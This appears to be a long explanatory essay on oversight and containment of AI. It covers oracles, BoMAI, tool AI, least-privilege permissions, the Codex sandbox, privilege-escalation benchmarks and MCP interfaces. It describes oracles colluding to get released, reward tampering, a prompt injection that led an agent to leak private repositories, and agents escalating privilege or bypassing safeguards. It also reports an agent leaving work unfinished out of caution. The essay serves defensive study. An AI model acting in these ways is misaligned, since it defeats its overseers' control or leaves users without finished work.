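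The counterfactual oracle's safety depends entirely on its incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke set no limit on how much data an answer may contain, so the action space can be as large as that of a command line. The scheme therefore requires that nobody can corrupt the scoring system. Erasure also has to be unpredictable, because an oracle that could tell when people were about to read its answer would expect zero reward whatever it wrote, and the scheme would no longer give it any reason to tell the truth. The argument applies to a system that chooses whatever earns the most reward and has no other tendencies left over from its training.

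### One answer from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle requires less trust in the system's motives. Its users draw up a list of permitted answers, check that none could lead to the oracle's release, and let the oracle choose one. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no. For users who want free text, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

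Suppose the list names four companies, and the users want the one whose shares will do best next week. If the chosen company turns out to rank r-th, the oracle's reward can be

(|L| − r) ÷ (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best company, 2/3 and 1/3 for the next two and 0 for the worst. Some answers need a comparison before anybody can score them. If the list names research projects, users can fund the recommended project and a random one, and base the reward on the difference.

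An answer chosen from a list of four carries at most 2 bits. The overseer can work out in advance what would happen if people acted on each answer, and remove any with unacceptable consequences. This check has to cover the case where an answer is wrong, because the oracle can still choose a wrong answer from a short list. If the overseer checks properly, even a malicious oracle can do no more harm with one answer than the worst answer left on the list would do.

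Now suppose a power grid company asks the oracle for 100 such answers in a day, to assign each of 100 substations to one of four maintenance slots. Any slot suits any single substation, because neighbouring substations can carry its load. Together the answers carry 200 bits and can form 4¹⁰⁰ schedules, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The engineers have vetted every answer the oracle can give, but not every schedule the answers can form, and one of those schedules shuts all 100 substations on the same afternoon.

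They can still rule out many of the bad schedules. A rule that no slot may hold more than 30 substations excludes the total blackout and a vast number of other schedules. If the remaining danger comes from pairs, such as two substations that supply the same hospital, the 4,950 pairs have 16 combinations each, and software can check all 79,200 cases almost instantly. Groups of three make about 10.3 million cases, which is still manageable. But a rule or a check catches only the kinds of combination somebody has thought of, and nobody can examine 10⁶⁰ schedules one at a time.

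Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a related problem with using several oracles. Suppose users believe that they can only be sure a message is safe if it is at most 5 bits long, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Even if every entry in L is safe, some pairs of entries may not be. If the users can score the first half only after they have read the second, both oracles can gain by completing a dangerous message that gets them released. The users should therefore score the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. For the same reason, an oracle's reward should depend only on its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

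These precautions remove the incentive to combine answers into something harmful, but harmful combinations can also arise by accident. If good weather makes Tuesday afternoon the best slot for each of 100 substations considered separately, an honest oracle will pick Tuesday afternoon for all of them.

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can also bring about what it predicts. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle names one or leaves a blank. A question about tomorrow's weather passes this test. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome. An oracle limited to a list of four answers can choose among at most four such outcomes, which the overseer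 can consider beforehand.

### Undecidability and the fixed list

One argument from computer science seems to show that no containment can be certain. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would include every program that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The input to these programs could be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating all this, which they say is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

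The reasoning goes back to the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could tell whether running any given program would harm people. For any program P and input, someone could write a new program that first runs P on that input in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

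The proof concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is harmless, or to refuse to run any program that nobody has cleared. The proof also doesn't apply to the output of an oracle with a short fixed list of answers, because the overseer doesn't have to predict what the program will do. A few lines of software can discard anything that isn't on the list, and a timer can supply a blank if no answer arrives within an hour. The user then sees one of four answers or a blank, whatever the program computes and even if it never finishes.

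This works only if the box has no other openings and the listed answers are actually harmless. The overseer still has to judge how people will react to each answer, which is an empirical question that no computation can settle. If one of the listed answers were "run the attached program", the undecidability result would apply again, because the overseer would have to judge whether an arbitrary program is safe.

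The number of maintenance schedules is finite, so the theorem does not rule out judging every one correctly. But a computer checking a billion schedules a second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years. For most real systems, the time needed to check every case is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability.

### An agent confined to a room and an episode

A fixed list can't supply a research plan or a long argument. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed system that can, because it exchanges free text with a person. The system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, which learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. A capable reinforcement learner has a reason to seek power, because if it controlled the source of its reward, it could set the reward to the maximum.

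BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives BoMAI a reward of zero for every remaining step. In a twenty-step episode, BoMAI can earn at most 20 points, or 5 if the operator leaves after five steps.

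BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the episode's reward. A plan to take over the world would therefore earn it nothing. Cohen and colleagues include an operator because no program can yet reward tasks such as constructing a good argument, not as a safety measure.

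This reasoning has a gap, which they point out. BoMAI has to learn what determines its reward. Its experience might suggest that the reward is whatever the operator types, or that it is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. Both hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. If BoMAI believes the second, it could benefit from tricking the operator into starting some process outside the box that would later alter the cell.

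To make BoMAI favour the safe hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a small program that can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens has to track only the room. A model in which outside events affect the current reward also has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory. Ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024 if β is one half and by ten billion if β is one tenth.

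The results depend on these assumptions:

- The true world-model is among those that BoMAI considers, and so is a correct model of its human mentor, who takes over for some episodes to show it what to do.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. A model is benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused.
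- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the assumption about the true models, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn more from it, and the chance of a takeover falls towards zero over time. They also prove that, if the assumption about memory holds too, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans with only benign models approaches one as β approaches zero.

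These results hold in the limit and don't bound how many episodes it takes to get there. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on, with the mentor's help, that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it, but the hope is that practical systems could copy its safe features.

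As evidence for the memory assumption, the same researchers examined software agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. The agents used more memory in larger environments, which the researchers treat as a proof of concept. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the assumption and adds variants of the agent for other uses.

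Even in the limit, BoMAI's answers are only as good as the operator's judgment, because its reward depends on convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception dangerous here, because people can adjust the system until it works. For example, the operator can use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last answer, and get better at judging answers over time. But this works only if somebody finds the mistake before acting on it. An operator who leaves with a convincing but faulty bridge design may get people killed, even though BoMAI had nothing to gain from the fault.

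### Tools in place of agents

BoMAI would otherwise seek power, and its surroundings make it safe. Another approach is not to build such a system. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, as an agent does, but reports the result instead of carrying out the action. The user can then ignore the result, change the aim or ask for alternatives.

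Tool AI in this sense does not act in the world but still does the same calculation. The essayist Gwern Branwen denies that such tools can compete with agents, but that is a separate question from how they affect oversight. A more basic objection is that even a tool has a goal. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives one such argument. Very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so it needs some process to select the correct ones, and that process is an optimisation with correct beliefs as its goal.

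A system can have a goal in this sense and only calculate, as a pocket calculator does when it selects one correct answer from many wrong ones. The goal becomes a problem when the system can also make its answers correct by changing the world, as in the forecast that raised a company's profit from 6 to 10.5. To find out whether a tool is safe, an overseer should therefore check whether anything in its training rewards it for how people respond to its answers.

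Limiting the subject matter also makes oversight easier. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles that handle only one domain, such as mathematics. If such an oracle has to supply a formal proof with each result, a simple program can check the proof, however long it is. The single rule of rejecting every proof that fails the check works against an unlimited number of wrong answers. The mathematician then only has to judge whether the theorem is the one she wanted. Answers in most other subjects are harder to check.

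In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a broader alternative called comprehensive AI services. He argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with lasting aims of its own. It could instead consist of many services, such as translation, design or programming, each with a bounded task, and some could develop new services. Services may act in the world, so the proposal mainly removes broad, lasting goals.

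Judging each service separately isn't enough, because if one service writes code, another approves it and a third installs it, together they can do what a single agent with all three powers can do. Drexler thought designers could readily prevent systems from colluding, for example by using systems with different knowledge and aims. That would answer Armstrong and O'Rourke's worry about oracles that complete each other's messages, but it wouldn't prevent accidents that happen even when every service does its task correctly.

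In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would explain the world from observations and answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists with research, check what AI agents are about to do, and help people build more capable AI systems, which Bengio and his co-authors consider particularly dangerous to do with agents.

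Bengio and his co-authors accept that a system without goals could acquire them. To reduce the risk that agency emerges, they suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world. If the objective depended on what happened after people read an answer, training could favour answers that changed the world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual queries, which applies the idea behind the counterfactual oracle to a much more general system. The paper sets out a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue it. No one has yet shown whether a system can become that capable without acquiring goals.

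If a Scientist AI is used as a check on agents, people still have to decide how much risk to allow. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and the check allows every action with an estimated chance of serious harm below one in 1,000. Even if every estimate is exactly right, the agent could cause up to ten serious harms a day on average. A limit of one in ten million would reduce that to at most about one every thousand days, but the check would probably block many useful actions. The right limit depends on how much the agent does and how much harm is tolerable.

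The designs differ in how they treat goals, memory and action in the world, and so in what they leave to people.

| Design | Goals | Memory | Action in the world | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | reward only for unread answers | learns from scored answers | text of any length | whether the forecast holds once people know it |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | reward for the next answer only | not restricted | one entry from a list | whether the entries are safe, alone and together |
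| Boxed myopic agent | reward for the current episode only | keeps all past episodes | text to one operator | whether a convincing answer is correct |
| Tool AI | an aim the user sets | not restricted | none beyond its reports | each recommendation and its side effects |
| Comprehensive AI services | a bounded task for each service | varies by service | some services act | what the services do in combination |
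| Scientist AI | none beyond accurate prediction | knowledge from training | none beyond its answers | how much risk to accept |

### When people always follow the advice

Tool-only designs rely on a person to decide whether to act on each answer. Suppose a firm's software recommends purchases and a buyer places every order it suggests. The software has no access to the ordering system, but each recommendation still leads to exactly one order, so the orders vary as much as the recommendations do. The buyer only passes the software's choices on to suppliers and doesn't regulate them.

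If she rejects two recommendations in every hundred, each decision to accept or reject carries at most 0.14 bits of information about the recommendation, or about 14 bits for the hundred. If the software chooses among 1,024 equally likely orders, its hundred recommendations carry 1,000 bits, but her oversight is still perfect if the two she rejects are the only bad ones.

An acceptance rate therefore can't show whether a person is overseeing a tool or just passing on its decisions. The firm could find out by planting errors. If it slips 20 bad recommendations into a month's work and she rejects 18, she is reading them. If she rejects only one, the system is in effect an agent placing its own orders, and she only delays them. The test covers only errors that its designers can recognise, so it reveals little about advice that no one can judge.

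Even a buyer who accepts every recommendation slows the software down, because she can place perhaps 60 orders an hour and software could place thousands. This gives her colleagues more time to notice a problem. People who carry out advice can also get information that the tool lacked. A driver following a recommended route will see that a bridge is closed, even if the map shows it as open.

Other advice gives the person who follows it no such chance. An engineer who asks a tool for a 200-line script and pastes it into a terminal without reading it learns no more by running it than an agent would. The script also runs with all her permissions. If she can delete the company's records, the tool-only system could delete them through her, while an agent that can act on its own but has permission only to read them could not.

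## Least-privilege permissions

The usual remedy for programs that run with too many permissions is the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed in a 1975 survey of how computer systems protect information that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They expected this to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Having fewer programs to audit reduces the variety an overseer has to deal with, so least privilege is a form of attenuation.

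Least privilege suits a program with a fixed job. A payroll program reads a table of hours and writes a table of payments, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs when she installs it. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because the agent is meant to work out its own steps. A developer who wants the agent to finish its work therefore has a reason to grant in advance every permission it might need.

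Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep each project in its own repository. If the user logs it in with one of the older kinds of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarise one repository's open issues (reported problems), it needs two read-only tools. For a user with 50 repositories, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (11 bits), and the task needs two (one bit).

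Excess permissions are common in computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another analysis that found 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Unused permissions matter less when their holder does the same thing every day, but an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. In one reported case, hostile text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but it would be too limited if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write permission, or to work in a different repository.

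### Five places to narrow an agent's authority

The simplest measure is to shorten the list of tools. For the issue summary, the assistant gets the two reading tools and not the other 38, so the overseer no longer has to think about merges, deletions and releases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems including AgenTRIM, which changes the list at each step. The software also has to refuse calls to tools that aren't on the list, because models sometimes call them anyway. In 96 of 544 tasks in the paper's own experiments, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, called a tool that didn't exist. A short list also makes some tasks fail. If an issue can only be understood from a proposed code change, and neither tool can open one, the summary will be incomplete.

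A tool on the list may still be unnecessary at a given moment. For example, the assistant might need to post its summary as a comment only once, at the end. If a gate opens the comment tool only then, the overseer doesn't have to consider comments at any other time. Somebody has to decide when a call is needed, and one causal test is whether the task would fail without it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa mention a method called risk-aware causal gating, which penalises high-risk tools when it selects a path to the goal. Gates work badly for investigation. A programmer looking for a bug may open twenty files, and no test applied beforehand could have identified the one that mattered.

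Permissions can also restrict arguments, the values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool. Most of an agent's variety can be in its arguments, as it was with the free-text command line. Progent lets developers write policies on individual tool calls. If a policy fixes the repository name, the overseer no longer has to worry about the user's other 49 repositories, but the agent can't explain issues that concern a shared library in one of them. Such rules work well for arguments with a few possible values. A rule can limit the length of a comment, but it can hardly limit the meaning.

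A tool can also return less data. If the reading tool removes the e-mail addresses of the people who reported the problems, the agent never has them, so the overseer doesn't have to ask where they might turn up later. But the agent also can't notice that six of the complaints came from the same customer. Other designs give the agent the data but restrict where that data can go afterwards, which allows more tasks but gives the overseer more rules to maintain.

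Finally, an agent may hand part of its work to another agent. If the helper has broader permissions, the first agent can use the helper to do things it isn't allowed to do itself, which makes the other restrictions much less useful. If a helper can never have more authority than the agent that called it, the overseer can treat the whole group as one agent. But this rule also excludes specialists that need more access than their caller, such as a security reviewer that needs an access log the calling agent can't read.

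### Fixed, per-task and per-step permissions

Developers can set these restrictions once, or reset them for every task or even every step. Suppose an agent handles 20 kinds of task, and each kind needs three permissions that no other kind uses. A fixed grant has to include all 60 permissions, so 57 go unused during any one task. A per-task grant includes only three, and a per-step grant often includes only one.

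Tighter grants require more decisions. If an agent carries out 100 tasks a day at 15 steps each, a person or program has to decide once for a fixed grant, 100 times a day for per-task grants and 1,500 times a day for per-step grants. People can't make 1,500 careful decisions a day, so software has to make most of them by rule. For per-task grants, the software has to estimate what each task will need before the agent starts. If it allows too much, the agent again has permissions it doesn't need. If it allows too little, the agent stops partway, which for some tasks is worse than never starting. For example, a database half moved to a new format may be unusable.

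Per-step permissions can also miss a dangerous combination of steps. An agent might read customer records at step 3 and post to a public page at step 9, and each permission may have been justified when it was granted. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose making permissions depend on history. In their scheme, elastic least privilege, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can ask for more within limits set by its owner. A separate program, the issuer, lends each extra permission for a limited time. It also records every kind of access the session has had, because data the agent has read stays in its context after the permission to read it has lapsed. Sub-agents inherit this record.

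The issuer refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination. The main one consists of untrusted text, sensitive data and a means of changing or contacting the outside world. Short of that, extra authority costs more the closer a session comes to the combination. The multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three elements it is 1.5, with two it is 3, and with all three it would be infinite. Cost also rises with the power of the permission, and the authors suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent sees these costs, pays them out of a budget that refills over time, and can give back authority it no longer needs.

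This scheme forbids any session in which an agent reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send something out, so an overseer could stop considering such sessions. That rules out a useful agent that reads customers' letters, looks up their accounts and replies to them, so a person would have to do one of those steps. The proposal includes no experiment and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

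### What the user meant and what the permission allows

In the elastic scheme, a permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as "write" with "the code of this repository". These pairs don't express the purpose of a user's request. An agent asked to fix a failing build needs permission to write to the code, and the same permission lets it make the build pass either by repairing the fault or by deleting the test that revealed it.

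The overseer can narrow the gap by dividing resources more finely. If the agent may write to the program but not to its tests, it can't delete a test, but it also can't do the job when a test is wrong, which happens fairly often in programming. Each division adds rules, and eventually the rules have more variety than their author can keep track of.

The opposite error is to assume that an agent can do only what its listed tools allow. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause the whole deployment to perform, including through any password or server it can reach. If an agent may read a file that contains a password, the overseer has to count everything that password gives access to as part of the agent's authority. GitLab, whose platform runs coding agents for its customers, makes the same point about lists of approved internet addresses,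 because each service on the list adds its own connections to what the agent might reach.

### The Codex sandbox

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's account of how its programming agent, Codex, runs commands on the user's computer within limits on file and network access that the user controls. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs, so this is boxing on a small scale. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but it can write only in the workspace (the folder where the user is running it) and cannot access the internet.

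The three limits differ in strictness, and much of the difference comes from what programming requires. Compilers, libraries and settings are spread all over a disk, and an agent that couldn't read them couldn't build or test much. But permission to read them also exposes private files. Writing is more dangerous than reading, but most changes in a programming task are to one project, where programmers usually keep earlier versions and can undo a mistake. Closing the network keeps private files from leaving by that route and hostile web pages from coming in, which makes the broad permission to read much easier to accept.

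These defaults depend on each other, because broad read access is tolerable while the network is closed but becomes a risk once a user opens it. For that case, OpenAI offers a profile that stops the agent from reading chosen files, such as those that hold passwords, while still letting it write to the workspace.

With Codex's defaults in place, the overseer doesn't have to consider whether a command might damage other projects or the operating system, or send messages to strangers. She can inspect the changed files at the end instead of checking each command. She still has to inspect them, because someone may later run a program that Codex wrote outside the sandbox, with their own permissions.

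Tasks that fail under the defaults include downloading a missing library, looking up current documentation on the web, publishing finished code and editing a second project that shares code with the first. OpenAI says actions outside the limits are often mundane. In its illustrative figures from internal use, which it says depend on the setting, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed a decision, and an automatic reviewer refused seven. The sandbox thus removed about 93 per cent of the decisions, though nearly all the remaining requests were harmless.

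Users can widen an agent's limits by switching profiles or by adding rules for particular commands. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. The first only reads, the second also writes in the workspace, and the third, which has "danger" in its name, removes the local restrictions. A user whose work keeps running into the second profile's limits will be tempted to switch to the third, so a default that is too strict can lead to no local restrictions. A rule lets the user allow a particular command without switching profiles. It matches the beginning of a command and allows it outside the sandbox, forbids it or makes Codex ask first. OpenAI uses such rules internally to allow common harmless commands and to block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them.

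A permission rule that matches only the beginning of a command treats every possible ending alike. This is safe for a command that displays a proposed change, because displaying the wrong one does little harm. But a rule that allowed every command beginning with the name of a programming language would allow every program in that language, so a single line of configuration would restore the variety that the sandbox had removed.

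### How agents choose among permitted tools

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the model may still have several tools to choose from for the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models choose tools with more privilege than the task needs. In one task, the agent must change the manager recorded for an employee. Three tools do this through the personnel department's normal procedure, with its checks and log. Three others do it with far more authority, for instance by writing directly to the database.

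They define the fault precisely. Let U be the set of tools that would be sufficient for the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of a tool t. Choosing a tool t_h is over-privileged if U contains some tool t_ℓ with

p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h).

The benchmark has 544 tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task offers three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any one of which is enough to complete it. Two language models had to agree that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The agent has five turns. Low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, to test whether the agent retries, switches to a similar tool or uses a high-privilege one.

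Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks before they had tried all the weaker ones, which confirms the figure that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Such use became much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 tasks, but used one after a single tool had failed in 13 tasks and after two had failed in 35. The models also skipped safety checks or used administrator rights more often than they acted on more people or systems than necessary. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the rate was 45.7 per cent in tasks that offered a way round a safeguard and 13.1 per cent in tasks that offered a wider scope.

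In a second set of experiments on the same 544 tasks, Parkinson and colleagues found that this measure misses much of the agents' use of high-privilege tools. It doesn't count escalations after the agent has tried all three weak tools, although each of them would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0 per cent of tasks but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3 per cent. The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9 per cent in the original study and 12.9 per cent in the second, so a single percentage for a model is a poor guide to how it will behave in another firm's software.

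The main experiment tested whether agents would choose better if they could see how powerful each tool is. It added a note to every tool's description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. It compared the notes alone, an instruction to follow least privilege alone, and both together. The notes alone cut premature escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes about response times didn't cut it on any model. On four models, however, later escalation offset most of this drop, because agents tried the weak tools and then used the strong one anyway. The notes and the instruction together did better.

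| Model | Any high-privilege use, no help | With notes and instruction | Finished without high privilege, no help | With notes and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

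In most tasks, Claude tried each weak tool once, received three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem, often adding that it had deliberately left the stronger tools alone. An overseer would welcome that report, but Claude's restraint left the work unfinished. Llama-3.1-8B finished 82.0 per cent of tasks without the notes and 45.2 per cent with them, because the notes led it to call non-existent tools far more often.

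Developers can also train models to prefer less-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues first tested whether ordinary safety training would instill this preference. They trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly. Refusing harmful requests and choosing tools with no more privilege than a task needs are evidently separate skills, at least in models of this size.

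They then trained three small Qwen models, first on worked examples of cautious tool use and then on simulated tasks. The reward was highest for finishing a task with low-privilege tools, and the penalty was heaviest for choosing a high-privilege tool without trying any other. Failed attempts that used only low-privilege tools could earn partial credit. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and the models kept at least 95.8 per cent of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The training tasks differed from the test tasks but followed the same design, with interchangeable tools and temporary errors. It is unknown how much of this caution would remain in software with dozens of partly overlapping tools.

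### Limits outside the model

Notes, instructions and training change only how often an agent uses the strong tools. GPT-5.2's 2.4 per cent, one of the best results in the table, would still mean 240 uses of excessive authority in 10,000 such tasks, if rates from a simulation carried over to real work. If the overseer takes away the strong tools, the number is zero and she no longer has to think about them, whatever model she uses next year. Persuasive text that the agent reads can't change this, because it can't add a permission to the agent's credential.

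The benchmark doesn't measure what would be lost by removing the more powerful tools, because a weaker tool was enough in all 544 tasks. In a real company, the normal procedure is sometimes down for a day or can't correct a record that it corrupted. Without the more powerful tools, the task then has to wait for a person with more authority. That delay is acceptable for recording an employee's new manager, but not for restoring a failed hospital system.

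Enforcement does little to guide the choice between two tools that an agent needs for different tasks. If the agent edits single records in the morning and rebuilds the whole database at night, a fixed grant includes both tools, and only the model's own choices keep it from using the more powerful one in the morning. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues therefore describe their notes as a complement to enforcement. They add that the notes must come from a source that the agent's input can't alter. The notes' accuracy seems to matter less, since replacing 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the effect on the two models they tested.

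The elastic scheme combines the two approaches. Earlier schemes gave employees a budget for risky access and relied on their wish to avoid an audit. An agent does not fear audits, so the issuer enforces the budget, and the visible prices only help the agent plan within it.

Limits outside the model hold only while somebody keeps them working. Codex relies on the operating system to enforce its restrictions, and every program that a command starts inherits them, so the agent can't escape by starting another program. GitLab's sandbox needs certain software and system rights to start. If they are missing, the agent's job runs without the sandbox and a warning appears in the log. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless something explicitly grants it, so that mistakes tend to result in refusal.

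Since version 19.6, GitLab's customers can switch on a setting that makes a job fail if the sandbox can't start. The setting can't guarantee complete isolation, because it depends on detecting the sandbox program, and projects that use their own software environment supply that program themselves. GitLab advises customers to test their rules with a job that prints what it could and couldn't reach. With the setting on, a fault in the sandbox also stops jobs that would otherwise have run, usually without harm.

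## Narrow and standardised interfaces

Permissions settle which tools an agent may use. The interface, the agreed form in which the agent sends requests and receives results, limits what it can ask of each tool. A narrow interface accepts few distinct requests, while a standardised one gives all requests the same form. An interface can have either property without the other. A vending machine with four buttons is narrow even if no other machine has the same buttons, and e-mail is standardised even though people can write almost anything in it. Narrowing an interface reduces what an agent can do. Standardising it leaves the agent's options unchanged but makes it easier for one check to cover many tools.

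### A payment as a sentence and as a form

Suppose an agent requests payments by typing a sentence of up to 140 characters, which a clerk reads and carries out. "Pay Hansen the usual, plus what we still owe from May" would be a valid request, but the clerk would have to work out which Hansen the agent means, how much is usual, and whether the firm owes anything from May.

With 95 printable characters, the agent can type about 8 × 10²⁷⁶ different strings, or 920 bits. Most are gibberish and many of the others request the same payment, so it is fairer to count distinct payments. If account numbers have 16 digits, amounts go up to a million in steps of a hundredth, and the bank handles 100 currencies, the agent can request 10²⁶ different payments, or 86 bits.

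Now the firm replaces the sentence with a form. The payee must be one of 40 listed suppliers, the amount must be between €0.01 and €500, and the currency is always the euro. That leaves 40 × 50,000 = 2,000,000 possible requests, or about 21 bits. A few lines of software can check all three fields, so the clerk only has to decide whether the firm owes the money. Software can check that too if the firm lets the agent send only the number of an unpaid invoice.

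| What the agent sends | Possible requests | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence of 140 characters | about 8 × 10²⁷⁶ | 920 |
| Any account, amount and currency | 10²⁶ | 86 |
| Listed payee, capped amount, euros only | 2,000,000 | 21 |
| The number of one of 60 unpaid invoices | 60 | 6 |

Each step down the table excludes something useful. The form doesn't allow a deposit to a new supplier, and the invoice number doesn't allow paying half now and half on delivery, so a person has to handle those cases. The form also doesn't limit the number of requests. An agent that sends 1,000 valid requests a day can pay out half a million euros, so the firm needs a limit on the daily total as well.

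Payment forms often include a free-text line for a reference. A 140-character line restores all 920 bits, just as the 200-character command allowed more variety than every fixed tool. The reference can't change the payee or the amount, but the supplier's staff will read it.

### One protocol for many tools

The best-known standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a code editor with an assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, for example for a company's database. For each server, the host runs a client, which handles the connection. They work together in three steps:

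1. **Discovery.** The client asks the server for its list of tools. It may first ask which versions and features of the protocol the server supports.
2. **Description.** For each tool, the server returns a name, an explanation in plain language and a schema, which defines the fields of a valid request in a form that software can check.
3. **Calling.** The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the field values to the server, and the result goes back to the model.

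One of the overview's examples is a weather tool whose location field accepts any text but whose units field accepts only metric, imperial or kelvin. A payment tool could list the 40 suppliers and the €500 cap in the same way, though the protocol doesn't require it to. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, includes an example of a clock tool that takes no input, so only one request is possible. It also includes a database tool that accepts any query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Both interfaces are equally standardised, but the clock has zero bits of variety and the database tool has as many as the longest query allows.

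The argument for the standard is that one checker can cover every tool. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should decide whether to authorise each tool call as it is made, when a model's plan becomes an outside action. If every call has the same form, a single gateway between the agent and its servers can log each call, refuse unlisted tools, reject values that don't fit the schema and hold some calls for a person to review. In Ashby's terms, the standard leaves the agent's variety unchanged but lets each of the overseer's responses counter more of it.

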